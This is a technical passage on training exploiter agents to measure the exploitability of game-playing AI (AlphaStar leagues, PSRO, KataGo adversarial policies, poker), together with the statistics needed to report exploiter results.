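Each kind of exploiter improved both measures. The Elo ratings come from games against a fixed set of test agents, including 17 that had learned specific human strategies without exploiters, and 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from the full league. Testing against these league exploiters may raise the third row's Elo rating, because its main agents had trained against exploiters of the same kind.

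*Relative population performance* compares two leagues of agents. The score is the first league's expected result when both sides play optimal mixtures of their own agents. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a measure of exploitability, but it covers only opponents already in the other league, so a weakness that no agent in either league exploits does not affect the score.

A second comparison, among leagues without exploiters, shows why Elo alone is a poor guide. Plain self-play reached an Elo of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of the mixed method that the league used. But its lowest win rate against its own earlier versions averaged 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for the mixed method. The self-play agent was improving overall while losing its ability to beat some old opponents.

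### Policy-space response oracles

League training resembles an older and more formal method, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. An "oracle" here is any procedure that takes an opponent's strategy and returns a response to it. PSRO works in rounds:

1. Start each player with a small set of strategies, such as one that plays at random.
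2. Play the strategies against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture of strategies for each player.
4. Freeze both mixtures, and train a new strategy for each player against the other player's mixture.
5. Add the new strategies to the sets and return to step 2.

Step 4 is the same problem as training an exploiter. The victim is a mixture that picks one of its strategies at the start of each game.

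The choice in step 3 determines the algorithm. Putting all the weight on the newest strategy gives repeated best responses, which can cycle forever. Equal weights give fictitious play. Using a Nash equilibrium of the table, with exact best responses in step 4, gives the *double oracle* algorithm.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose double oracle starts with only rock. The best response is paper, so both players add it. In the game with just rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. Once they add scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. No response to this earns more than zero, so the algorithm stops.

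Double oracle always stops at an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game, because every round before the last adds at least one new deterministic strategy and there are only finitely many. It may have to add all of them, as it did here. According to the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) shows that the number of rounds grows exponentially in some games with many steps and hidden information, under certain assumptions about how the algorithm breaks ties.

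An equilibrium of the payoff table can also be a poor training target before the algorithm finishes, because a new strategy gets no training in parts of the game that the equilibrium mixture never reaches. Lanctot and colleagues give every strategy in the set a minimum probability so that new strategies train against a wider range of play.

Like PSRO, the league adds learned responses to a growing pool, but it trains each kind of agent against a different target. The convergence results for PSRO and fictitious play apply to a mixture of strategies. DeepMind's final agents for the three races were each a single network, so those results would not cover them even if the league met all the other conditions.

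### When the response is only approximate

Double oracle can tolerate small errors in its best responses. Let $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ be the equilibrium of the table, and let $\beta_1$ be the oracle's response to $\sigma_2$. Suppose $\beta_1$ earns at most $\epsilon$ less than a true best response, and the algorithm stops because $\beta_1$ does no better than $\sigma_1$. Then

$$\max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \sigma_2) \le u_1(\beta_1, \sigma_2) + \epsilon \le u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) + \epsilon.$$

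The same holds for the second player, so neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching strategies. NashConv is therefore at most $2\epsilon$ and exploitability at most $\epsilon$. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves a version of this result.

The guarantee requires a known $\epsilon$, which deep reinforcement learning does not provide. If the learner in the rock-paper-scissors example never discovers scissors, it finds nothing that beats "always play paper", so the process stops there. The measured gain is zero, although that strategy's exploitability is 1.

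Missing an improvement in one round matters less if the process continues. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO still converges in finite games, given enough rounds, if every round has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. Nobody can run a large game for long enough to rely on this. When the process ends because the learner has found no improvement, they suggest calling the result a *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium*, meaning "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE". The idea comes from *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018), which defines equilibrium for players that can compute only some of their possible responses.

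Occasionally, a known limit on the payoff guarantees that a learned response can't be improved. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) uses an exact oracle for the attackers, who have a fixed library of strategies, and deep reinforcement learning for the other side. In general, the paper calls its output an "empirical equilibrium" because the learned responses have no known error bound. But the number of captures can't fall below zero, so if the final solution allows none, the learned side can't do any better. The result is then a true equilibrium of the game with that library, provided the payoff table is accurate.

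Lanctot and colleagues could measure the remaining error exactly in Leduc poker. PSRO's NashConv fell quickly at first and then leveled off. Another method, based on fictitious play, improved more slowly at first but ended less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues attribute the difference to where each method mixes its strategies. PSRO picks a whole strategy at the start of a game, while the other method learns how to randomize at each decision, including those late in a hand. Imperfect responses may therefore explain only part of PSRO's remaining exploitability.

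### Making the exploiters cheaper or stronger

AlphaStar's league is hard to reproduce with less compute. *TStarBot-X* (2020), another StarCraft project, found that a single exploiter training period with as many steps as AlphaStar's would take more than ten days. With shorter periods, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and this got worse as training went on.

Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, speed up the search by using the victim's own judgment. Ordinarily an exploiter learns only at the end of a game whether its moves worked. Their exploiter also receives a signal after each move, based on how good the victim considers its new position. In slightly simplified form, the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

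$$R(s,a) - \alpha\gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{victim}}(s',a').$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $Q_{\text{victim}}$ is the victim's estimate of its own future reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the signal. The exploiter receives more reward for moving to positions where $Q_{\text{victim}}$ is low.

The victim's estimates are imperfect, so $\alpha$ has to be small. An exploiter that simply reversed the victim's evaluations learned as well as the normal version in tic-tac-toe, where those evaluations were perfect, but lost most of its games in Connect 4, where the victim looked only three moves ahead. The normal version, with $\alpha = 0.01$, still learned faster than an exploiter without the extra signal.

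In the fighting game For Honor, Bairamian and colleagues ran small leagues with one main agent and one main exploiter. An exploiter joined the pool when it won 85 percent of duels against a frozen copy of the main agent. In just over 100 hours, the new method produced 16 such exploiters and the standard one produced 13. The best main agent from the new method's league played 1,000 duels against each of three main agents from leagues with other exploiters, and won 66 to 80 percent of the duels against each.

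The standard league's agent lost 80 percent of these duels, which gives a lower bound of about 0.6 on its exploitability. The duels give no bound above zero for the winner. The method may also miss the most serious weaknesses, since it steers the exploiter away from positions that the victim evaluates as good for itself. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was high just before it lost to the pass exploit, so this signal would have steered an exploiter away from the moves that beat it.

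Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, make the exploiters stronger by telling them where to look. Their system, ROA-Star, uses 193 build orders from human games, each listing the first 20 buildings and units a player makes. At each reset, an exploiter takes one of three forms:

- With 30 percent probability, it copies the current main agent and practices one of the build orders with which that agent wins most often. This concentrates its training on details of execution.
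- With 50 percent probability, it returns to the human-imitating network and practices a build order that the main agent carries out badly. It earns a reward for each correct item until its first mistake.
- With 20 percent probability, it searches freely, as in AlphaStar.

The second form can learn strategies that exploiters do not learn from AlphaStar's rewards. In six unusual build orders, exploiters trained with AlphaStar's rewards never correctly completed the last item. With the new method, they did so in 50 to 80 percent of the attempts in which everything before it was correct.

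Huang and colleagues also trained a copy of AlphaStar's league on the same hardware for ten days, then played the agents from both leagues against each other. The table shows how the two main agents performed against all the models in both leagues.

| | AlphaStar (copy) | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst win rate against any one model | 1% | 44% |

ROA-Star's agents also learned to predict and scout the opponent's strategy, so the exploiters are not the only source of the improvement. In its worst matchup, the AlphaStar copy won 1 percent of its games, so its exploitability was at least about 0.98 in this one-map, one-race setting. ROA-Star won 44 percent in its worst matchup, which would give a bound of 0.12, but each pair played only 100 games and this was the lowest of many results, so chance could explain the shortfall from 50 percent.

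Small games allow simpler leagues, such as the one *Strategy Masking* (2025) used to produce capable opponents for the bluffing card game Coup. Every 50,000 games, the league froze a copy of the main agent and trained a new exploiter from random weights for another 50,000 games. The paper calls this a main exploiter, but it trained against the whole current league, so it was closer to AlphaStar's league exploiters than to AlphaStar's main exploiters. Other designs reward exploiters for differing from one another.

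### What a league exploiter's win rate measures

The main exploiters' results in the AlphaStar league got worse as training continued. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. It could also mean that the exploiters were failing to keep up, and later work supports that possibility. In Huang and colleagues' copy of the league, the exploiters also became less effective against the main agent, even though that agent had a 1 percent win rate against its worst opponent.

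Part of the difficulty is that a league exploiter's opponent changes during training. AlphaStar's main agents kept learning while the main exploiters trained against them, and the league added a new copy of each main agent to the pool every 2 billion steps. An exploiter that used its full 4 billion steps therefore finished against a considerably different agent from the one it started against. A win rate collected over that period does not bound the exploitability of any single version.

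The exploiter also gets little training. Huang and colleagues put the training of an AlphaStar main agent at about 190 billion steps, so a main exploiter had at most 2 percent as many before its reset. In ROA-Star the limit was about 1 percent. About that much training was enough to beat the simulated robots, but the cyclic exploit of KataGo took more computation relative to KataGo's own training.

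Even with fixed agents and a larger budget, the finished agent has already trained against the exploiters in its pool. Suppose 100 separate lines of play beat an agent, and the league's exploiters find ten. The agent learns to answer those ten, and every exploiter in the league now loses. An ideal opponent would use one of the other 90, so the agent's exploitability has not changed.

A low exploiter win rate at the end of training is therefore a training result, like a model's accuracy on its training data. The For Honor leagues even required a low rate before moving on. A main agent counted as converged only when it won at least 85 percent of its duels against every agent in the pool, so each exploiter's win rate had to fall to 15 percent or less, even if the main agent still had weaknesses.

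AlphaStar's 17 validation agents avoid this problem because the main agents never trained against them. The main agents beat a growing share of them over time, which is better evidence of progress. However, nobody had trained those opponents to beat the finished agent. The validation strategies included a "cannon rush", an early attack with defensive buildings. Huang and colleagues point out that strong human players easily beat AlphaStar with this strategy in its published online games.

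### Testing the finished agent with a new exploiter

To test the final agent properly, researchers freeze it after the league ends, train a new exploiter against it alone, and measure the result in new games. The exploiter may start from random weights, from human play or from an old league exploiter, as long as the agent can no longer adapt to what the exploiter learns. The training budget should not be limited to one league training period, since the exploiter no longer has to keep pace with a learning opponent.

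Vinyals and colleagues did not report this test for AlphaStar. They acknowledge that its online matches do not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. The matches were anonymous, and DeepMind stopped one series early when players identified the agent.

New agents were trained against frozen opponents, an equal mixture of ten early league exploiters, but only to compare learning methods. The basic method won 49 percent of games, one improvement raised this to 73 percent, and another raised it to 82 percent. If draws are negligible, the lower bound on the mixture's exploitability rises from below zero to 0.64. A test of the final agent would have depended just as much on the learning method.

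Huang and colleagues instead had three professional players each play ROA-Star 20 times, in two sessions a week apart, and let them study replays between games. ROA-Star's win rate fell as the players learned about it, and it finished with one 12–8 win and two 10–10 ties. This tests exploitability better than anonymous matches do, because the players knew their opponent and were looking for weaknesses. But 20 games each is very few, and the results give no lower bound above zero.

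At least one smaller league has been tested against new exploiters. In the Street Fighter experiments, PPO exploiters won 94 percent of their games against the frozen league agent, which gives a lower bound of 0.88 on its exploitability. Ding concludes that none of the training methods came close to a Nash equilibrium. The league was far smaller than AlphaStar's, so the result is weak evidence about how exploitable AlphaStar is.

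## Measuring what an exploiter wins

After training an exploiter, researchers freeze it too, play it against the victim for a set number of games, and average the results. The right way to calculate the average's error bar depends on the game and on how the researchers picked the exploiter.

### Wins and losses

If every game ends in a win or a loss and the games are independent, the number of wins follows a binomial distribution. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* comes directly from that distribution. Suppose the exploiter wins $k$ of $n$ games. The lower limit $p_L$ is the win probability at which $k$ or more wins would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. The upper limit $p_U$ is the one at which $k$ or fewer wins would be equally rare:

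$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.025.$$

The resulting interval contains the true win probability at least 95 percent of the time, however many games there are.

The cyclic exploiter of Wang and colleagues won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7 percent) against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval for the win rate is 94.3 to 96.9 percent. The corresponding lower bound on exploitability is 0.91, with an interval from 0.89 to 0.94, and 0.89 is the figure to rely on. A one-sided 95 percent interval raises the lower limit on the win rate only slightly, to 94.5 percent.

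The margin matters much more when each game takes so much compute that few can be played. Against KataGo with ten million visits, the same exploiter played only 50 games and won 72 percent of them. The interval runs from 57.5 to 83.8 percent, so the result supports a bound of 0.15 with 95 percent confidence, although the point estimate is 0.44.

A common shortcut is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed win rate. For the 1,052 games it gives almost the same interval as Clopper-Pearson, but it fails for extreme results. After 50 wins in 50 games its width is zero, while the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 92.9 to 100 percent.

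The binomial model still holds when card deals favor one side. *Seeding for Success* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2025) shows that the variance of a single win-or-loss result depends only on the average win probability, even if that probability changes from deal to deal. But each game needs a fresh deal. If the game and both agents are deterministic, a thousand games from the same seat are identical and count as only one. The model also fails when draws are frequent, and the standard error described below is then the better tool.

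### No wins at all

An exploiter that loses every game may still have a small chance of winning. If its win probability is $p$, it loses $n$ games in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper limit

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The pass exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched KataGo, so with 95 percent confidence it wins at most 0.3 percent of the time.

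This limit applies only to that exploiter. The cyclic exploiter later won all 1,048 of its games against the same patched network, which again played without search. The same formula puts its win rate at 99.7 percent or higher.

An exploiter that loses to a new defense can start winning again with more training. Wang and colleagues found that the cyclic exploiter won none of 50 games against a later KataGo network that had been trained on cyclic positions and was using 32 visits, which puts the upper limit on its win rate at about 6 percent. They then trained the exploiter for the equivalent of another 1,155 days on a V100 GPU. After that, it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network, even with the network using 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues likewise raised the original cyclic exploiter's win rate from 0 to 92 percent against a KataGo network that had learned to beat it. The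 extra training took 8 percent as much computation as training the defense.

More games against a failed exploiter bring $3/n$ closer to zero but provide no information about other opponents, so $3/n$ is not an upper bound on exploitability.

### Games with large swings

In poker the amount won matters as well as who wins, so researchers use the *standard error* of the average. If the payoffs from $n$ hands have mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the standard error is $s/\sqrt n$ and the 95 percent interval is

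$$\bar x \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

If a separate set of games measures each seat, with standard errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the standard error of the exploitability estimate is $\tfrac12\sqrt{e_1^2+e_2^2}$.

A single hand of no-limit hold'em can cost a player's whole stack, so $s$ is large. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, measured a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand in a version where each player starts with 100. By comparison, strong professionals win around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. That is an edge of 0.05 per hand. For the interval around such an average to exclude zero, a match needs about

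$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 13}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 260{,}000 \text{ hands}.$$

Even a match of this length would fail to detect a real edge of that size half the time, because the observed average falls below the true average in half of all matches.

The problem appeared at a smaller scale in 2015, when the poker program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which players consider a huge margin. After 80,000 hands over seven days, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the formula gives a margin of error of 9 big blinds per 100 hands, about the size of the loss.

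Successful exploiters often have a much larger edge. ISMCTS-BR won 1.259 big blinds per hand from the reproduction of Slumbot, and with the same standard deviation, that edge would be statistically distinguishable from zero after roughly 400 hands. Small edges matter when the victim is strong, but measuring them requires long matches, which take a long time if the victim is slow. They can also be expensive. *PokerSkill* (2026) puts the cost of running a leading language model as a poker player at $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands.

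### AIVAT

*AIVAT*, short for "action-informed value assessment tool", removes some of the luck from each hand before averaging. It has four steps:

1. Before the evaluation, choose a *baseline value function* $u$, which estimates how much a player will go on to win from any point in a hand. Burch and colleagues use the average results of agents playing against themselves.
2. After each hand, calculate a correction for every chance event and for every decision by a player whose strategy is known.
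3. Replace the hand's payoff with an average over all the private cards that the known player could have held. Weight each possibility by the chance that the player would have received those cards and played them the same way. The opponent cannot see these cards, so it would have acted identically.
4. Add the corrections to this payoff, and average the totals over all hands.

In its simplest form, the correction in step 2 is

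$$c = \sum_a p(a)\,u(a) - u(a_o),$$

where $p(a)$ is the known probability of outcome $a$, $u(a)$ is the baseline's estimate after that outcome, and $a_o$ is what actually happened. A lucky card makes $c$ negative, and an unlucky one makes it positive. The full method also averages each correction over the possible private cards.

The corrections introduce no bias because each one averages to zero. Outcome $a$ occurs with probability $p(a)$, so the expected value of $u(a_o)$ is $\sum_a p(a)u(a)$, the term it is subtracted from. This holds for any function $u$, so a poor baseline can add noise but not bias.

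In the three-card game, for example, suppose the exploiter receives each card equally often and the only correction is for its own card. A sensible baseline assigns 1 to the King, 0 to the Queen and −1 to the Jack. A bad one swaps the values of the King and Jack.

| Exploiter's card | Average payoff | Corrected, sensible baseline | Corrected, reversed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
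| Queen | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Jack | −1.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All three columns have the same average. The sensible baseline removes most of the spread between the cards, and the reversed one almost doubles it.

The probabilities $p(a)$ must be correct. If researchers cannot obtain the victim's action probabilities, they can leave out the corrections for its decisions, and the estimate will be noisier but still unbiased.

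Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of no-limit hold'em, using the strategy of only one of the two players. Correcting for chance events alone lowered the standard deviation from 26.0 to 21.3 chips per hand, where a big blind is 2 chips. Averaging over private cards as well lowered it to 16.1, and the full method to 8.1. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the full method reduced it by a factor of about ten, which would bring the 260,000 hands in the example above down to about 25,000.

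How much AIVAT reduces the standard deviation depends on how well its baseline fits the two players. In Leduc poker, when an equilibrium strategy played against itself and the baseline came from the same strategy, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 3.5 chips to less than 0.01. Burch and colleagues then replaced one player with an agent that called or raised at random. The standard deviation fell only from 5.8 to 1.4 when they used the equilibrium player's strategy alone, and to 1.8 when they used both players' strategies. Using both was worse because the extra corrections relied on values that were wrong for the random player.

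Exploiter tests probably have the same difficulty. Researchers usually run both agents, so they can correct for every decision, but an exploiter often leads the victim into positions that the victim never reached in self-play. A baseline learned from the exploiter's training games against the victim would probably fit better than one learned from the victim's self-play.

Recent evaluations report larger gains than the original tenfold one. *PokerSkill* estimates that AIVAT makes its 5,000-hand matches as precise as matches of about 150,000 hands. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) analyzed 71,439 hands played by 15 versions of language-model agents and found a median 54-fold reduction in variance, with a range of 24-fold to 86-fold.

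### Tuned baselines and early stopping

AIVAT's guarantee assumes that the baseline does not depend on the hands it corrects. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) broke this assumption by tuning baselines on the same 10,000 hands they were meant to correct, which were published hands that the poker program Pluribus had played against professionals. For each of the 14 players, one baseline made the player appear to be winning, with overwhelming statistical significance, and another made the player appear to be losing just as significantly. A researcher could report a large exploit where none exists this way, so the baseline has to be fixed before the evaluation games begin.

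Kim and Sandholm also propose a new estimator that gives less weight to hands where the baseline is uncertain. It reduced the standard error from 99 to 75 thousandths of a big blind per hand, equivalent to needing 43 percent fewer hands. However, the 99 comes from using their own baseline with equal weights, which did worse than no correction. The uncorrected results had a standard error of 88, so the new estimator requires about 27 percent fewer hands than counting chips. Unequal weights can also introduce bias. Kim and Sandholm estimate it at only 3 thousandths here, but any upward bias weakens a lower bound.

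Stopping as soon as the results look significant causes a different problem, a high rate of false findings. Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 matches of up to 5,000 hands in which the true edge was zero. They checked an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval after every hand from the thirtieth onward and stopped the match when the interval excluded zero. This produced a false finding in 61 percent of the matches, usually within the first hundred hands.

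AV-AIVAT combines AIVAT with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with 95 percent probability, all contain the true value. Researchers can therefore stop the evaluation at any time. The baseline can also keep learning during the evaluation, as long as each hand's correction uses only earlier hands.

AV-AIVAT comes in two forms. The approximate form stops early but gave false findings in 10 percent of the simulated matches, twice the intended rate. The exact form needs a guaranteed limit on the size of a corrected payoff, which Li and colleagues derived for Leduc poker but not for no-limit hold'em. AIVAT also helps the exact form much less. For a margin of one big blind in no-limit hold'em, it cut the number of hands by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 74 for the approximate form. For most exploiter tests, it is simpler to fix the number of games in advance and use an ordinary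 confidence interval.

### Duplicate deals

Another way to reduce the effect of luck is to play every deal twice, swapping seats the second time, so that each side gets both sets of cards. This suits exploitability, which is already an average over the two seats, and it requires no baseline or knowledge of either strategy.

Counting only wins and losses, Goodman and colleagues estimate that duplicate deals reduce the variance per game in poker from 0.249 to 0.113. In the ten other tabletop games they compared, the reduction was at most 18 percent. These estimates assume two equally skilled agents. An exploiter and its victim may play the same cards so differently that less of the luck cancels out.

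The two games in a pair are not independent, so the Clopper-Pearson interval no longer applies to the total number of wins. Researchers should average the two results in each pair and calculate the standard error from those averages. Neither agent may carry memory from the first game to the second, or it would know the other's hidden cards.

### Choosing the best of several exploiters

When researchers report only the best of several exploiters, its average tends to be too high, because luck helps determine which exploiter comes first. If ten exploiters are equally good and their errors are roughly normal, the highest average exceeds the true value by about 1.5 standard errors on average. With a hundred exploiters, the excess is about 2.5 standard errors. It is smaller if one exploiter is clearly better than the rest, because luck then has less influence on the ranking.

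Reporting the best result among several exploiters can push a lower bound above the true exploitability. Suppose ten exploiters each play 1,000 games of rock-paper-scissors against a victim that plays each move a third of the time. All ten have expected winnings of zero. The standard error of each exploiter's average winnings is about 0.026, so the best of the ten averages will be around 0.04 on average and almost always above zero.

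When payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the standard deviation of a single game is at most 1. Choosing the best of ten exploiters then inflates the measured winnings, on average, by at most about 0.005 with 100,000 games per exploiter and 0.05 with 1,000. The NashDreamer protocol uses 100,000 games per exploiter, so selection inflates the sum over the two seats by at most about 0.01. With 1,000 games, the inflation could reach 0.1, more than half of NashDreamer's lowest reported value, 0.168.

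To correct this, researchers can choose the exploiter on one set of games and report its average on a fresh set. Luck in the first set does not carry over, so the new average is unbiased, though it still needs its own error bar. If playing fresh games is impractical, researchers can calculate a stricter lower limit for each exploiter. With ten exploiters and a 0.5 percent risk of error for each, the highest of the ten limits is a valid bound with at least 95 percent confidence.

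The same applies to choosing among saved versions of one exploiter or among search settings. Wang and colleagues plotted the cyclic exploiter's progress using 50 games per saved version. Near a 50 percent win rate, an interval from 50 games extends about 14 points either way, so the highest point on such a curve may reflect a lot of luck. They reported more than 1,000 games for the strongest version, so any luck in its original 50 could have changed the final figure only slightly.

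### Games, exploiters and victims

An error bar calculated from games shows how precisely researchers have measured one exploiter's winnings against one victim. Results also vary with the random seeds used to train the exploiter and the victim. Which of these sources of variation matter depends on the claim.

| Claim | Variation to measure |
|---|---|
| This victim's exploitability is at least 0.5 | Games |
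| This method of training exploiters reliably finds the weakness | Games and exploiter seeds |
| Exploiters win less from victims trained by method A than by method B | Games, exploiter seeds and victim seeds |

One successful exploiter, such as the cyclic exploiter of KataGo, is enough to give a lower bound on a victim's exploitability. Playing more games was the right way to make that result more precise.

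Training exploiters with several seeds helps researchers estimate how much another run might find. In Holeček and Lisý's Battleship experiments, against victims trained by MMD with NashDreamer, the best of ten exploiters per seat gave an approximate NashConv of 0.817, while the average of all ten gave 0.612. Luck in the games can explain only about 0.01 of that gap, and the rest reflects real differences between the exploiters. Training only one exploiter per seat would, on average, have found about a quarter less than the best of ten.

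For claims about a training method, more games cannot make up for too few victims. Suppose researchers train $V$ victims, train $E$ exploiters against each, play $N$ games with each exploiter and average everything. The variance of the result is

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{VE} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{VEN},$$

where $\sigma_V^2$, $\sigma_E^2$ and $\sigma_G^2$ are the variances due to victims, exploiters and single games. Increasing $N$ shrinks only the last term. With one victim per method, even a million games could not show whether a difference comes from the method or from an unusual training run.

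Holeček and Lisý report ranges of two standard deviations across ten victims, which show how much individual victims differ, not how uncertain the average is. In Goofspiel after 30,000 steps, exploiters won 0.356 ± 0.291 against plain RNaD and 0.168 ± 0.139 against RNaD with NashDreamer. The ranges overlap, so some victims trained with plain RNaD probably lost less than some trained with NashDreamer. But the standard errors of the two averages are only about 0.046 and 0.022, so the difference of 0.188 is nearly four times its own standard error. Exploiters trained on this budget therefore win less, on average, from victims trained with NashDreamer in this game.

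## Testing exploiters where exploitability can be computed exactly

In a game small enough to compute an exact best response, researchers can measure how far an exploiter falls short of it. They train the exploiter against a victim, compute the best response to the same victim, and compare what the two earn. If the best response earns 0.50 and the exploiter earns 0.45, the exploiter has a shortfall of 0.05 and an accuracy of 90 percent. This test, called *calibration*, helps researchers interpret the exploiter's results in larger games, where they have no exact value for comparison.

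The exact exploitability and the learned exploiter's result must refer to the same strategy. A neural-network victim has no stored table of probabilities, so Holeček and Lisý build one by querying the network at every information state. Some of their victims learned partly from an imperfect model of the game, but Holeček and Lisý compute the best response in the real game, where an opponent could take advantage of the model's errors.

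### ISMCTS-BR against weak victims

Timbers and colleagues calibrated ISMCTS-BR, their exploiter that combines tree search with a learned network, against victims that chose moves at random and victims produced by ten iterations of CFR+. The CFR+ victims take the state of the game into account but are still exploitable after so few iterations. The table gives the share of the exact value that ISMCTS-BR achieved.

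| Game | Random play | CFR+, 10 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 97% | 99.9% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 95% | 95.7% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 97% | 99.5% |
| Scotland Yard, Glasses map | 99% | 94.9% |
| Scotland Yard, War Museum map | 96% | 99.9% |
| Scotland Yard, Queen Mary's Garden map | 98% | 99.6% |
| Scotland Yard, Kennington Double map | 99% | 97.6% |
| Leduc poker | 98% | – |
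| Limit hold'em | 90% | – |
| Connect 4 | 100% | – |
| Full Scotland Yard | 99% | – |
| Go | 100% | – |

Only two of these results are below 95 percent. For Go and full Scotland Yard, Timbers and colleagues assumed that a perfect opponent would beat random play every time. This assumption cannot overstate the exploiter's performance, because no opponent can win more than 100 percent of games.

They also tested simple poker strategies that ignore their cards.

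| Victim | Leduc poker | Limit hold'em | No-limit hold'em, four actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always calls | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Calls or raises with equal probability | 100% | 94% | 95% |
| Always raises | 99% | 89% | 77% |

The 77 percent figure probably understates how well the exploiter did. The no-limit percentages use 50 big blinds per hand as the exact value for every victim except the one that always folds. That is roughly what a best response wins from a victim that always calls, but it is only an upper limit for victims that raise. A victim that always raises makes its opponent put in money before all the cards are out, so even a perfect opponent may win much less than 50.

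These victims are also useful for finding bugs. Timbers and colleagues relied on them while developing ISMCTS-BR because they behave in different ways and their exact values were mostly known, even in games of very different sizes. For example, an exploiter that cannot take the blinds from a victim that always folds is faulty.

### Why percentages break down near zero

When Timbers and colleagues ran CFR+ for more than ten iterations, ISMCTS-BR's results stayed close to the exact values, but the percentages began to swing widely. If $e$ is the exact exploitability and $d$ is the exploiter's shortfall, the accuracy is

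$$\frac{e-d}{e} = 1 - \frac{d}{e}.$$

A shortfall of 0.01 gives an accuracy of 99 percent when the exact value is 1, 90 percent when it is 0.1, and 50 percent when it is 0.02. When the exact value is 0.005, the exploiter's result is negative and the accuracy is −100 percent. Sampling error also distorts accuracy more when the exact value is small, because it does not shrink along with the victim's exploitability.

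For strong victims, the shortfall is therefore more informative than the percentage. An exploiter that finds 95 percent of a random player's exploitability of 1 falls short by 0.05. With the same shortfall against a strong agent whose exploitability is 0.05, it would find nothing.

Exploiters can also be tested against equilibrium strategies, whose exploitability is exactly zero. Ding trained a DQN exploiter against such strategies in two small games and got results slightly below zero, even though the method reports the exploiter's best smoothed result during training, which tends to err upward. Ding concludes that DQN approximates the best response very well, but this is an easy test because many mediocre opponents also come close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, every opponent does. The results show that the method doesn't produce large false positives,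 but they can't show that it would find a real weakness.

### Victims of known exploitability in a takeover auction

A more informative calibration uses victims with a wide range of exploitability. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) did this with a simplified takeover auction. Two bidders compete for a company whose value neither knows. Each receives one or more noisy signals of the value and submits a sealed bid. The higher bidder pays its own bid and receives the company, and the other gets nothing. Each player's payoff is its profit minus the other's, which makes the game zero-sum.

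Naboulsi computed a near-equilibrium strategy and mixed it with random bidding in different proportions to create the victims. More random bidding made a victim more exploitable, and the game was small enough to calculate each victim's exploitability exactly. Naboulsi trained a PPO exploiter for each seat on 64,000 games and averaged its winnings over 20,000 more. The learned values below are averages over exploiters trained with five random seeds.

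| Signals per bidder | Exact exploitability | Learned estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.966 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 0.184 | 0.157 |
| 3 | about 0.05 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

The estimate of 0.903 exceeds the exact value only because of sampling error, which is about 0.01. Naboulsi judges the estimates reliable down to an exploitability of about 0.04 with one signal and about 0.10 with three. The shortfall stays between 0.022 and 0.027 in the first three rows for three signals. The exploiter therefore misses a small share of a large weakness but about half of a weakness of 0.05.

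### From three signals to eight

Naboulsi then used the same exploiter in an auction with six possible values, six possible bids and eight signals per bidder. This game has about $6 \times 10^{14}$ histories, or ways it can unfold, compared with 2.8 million in the three-signal game. The victims were agents trained with PPO or a variant called PPG.

| Victim in the eight-signal auction | Learned estimate |
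|---|---|
| Random bidding | 0.999 |
| Bids its best estimate of the company's value | 0.071 |
| Trained with PPO | 0.000 |
| Trained with PPG | 0.000 |

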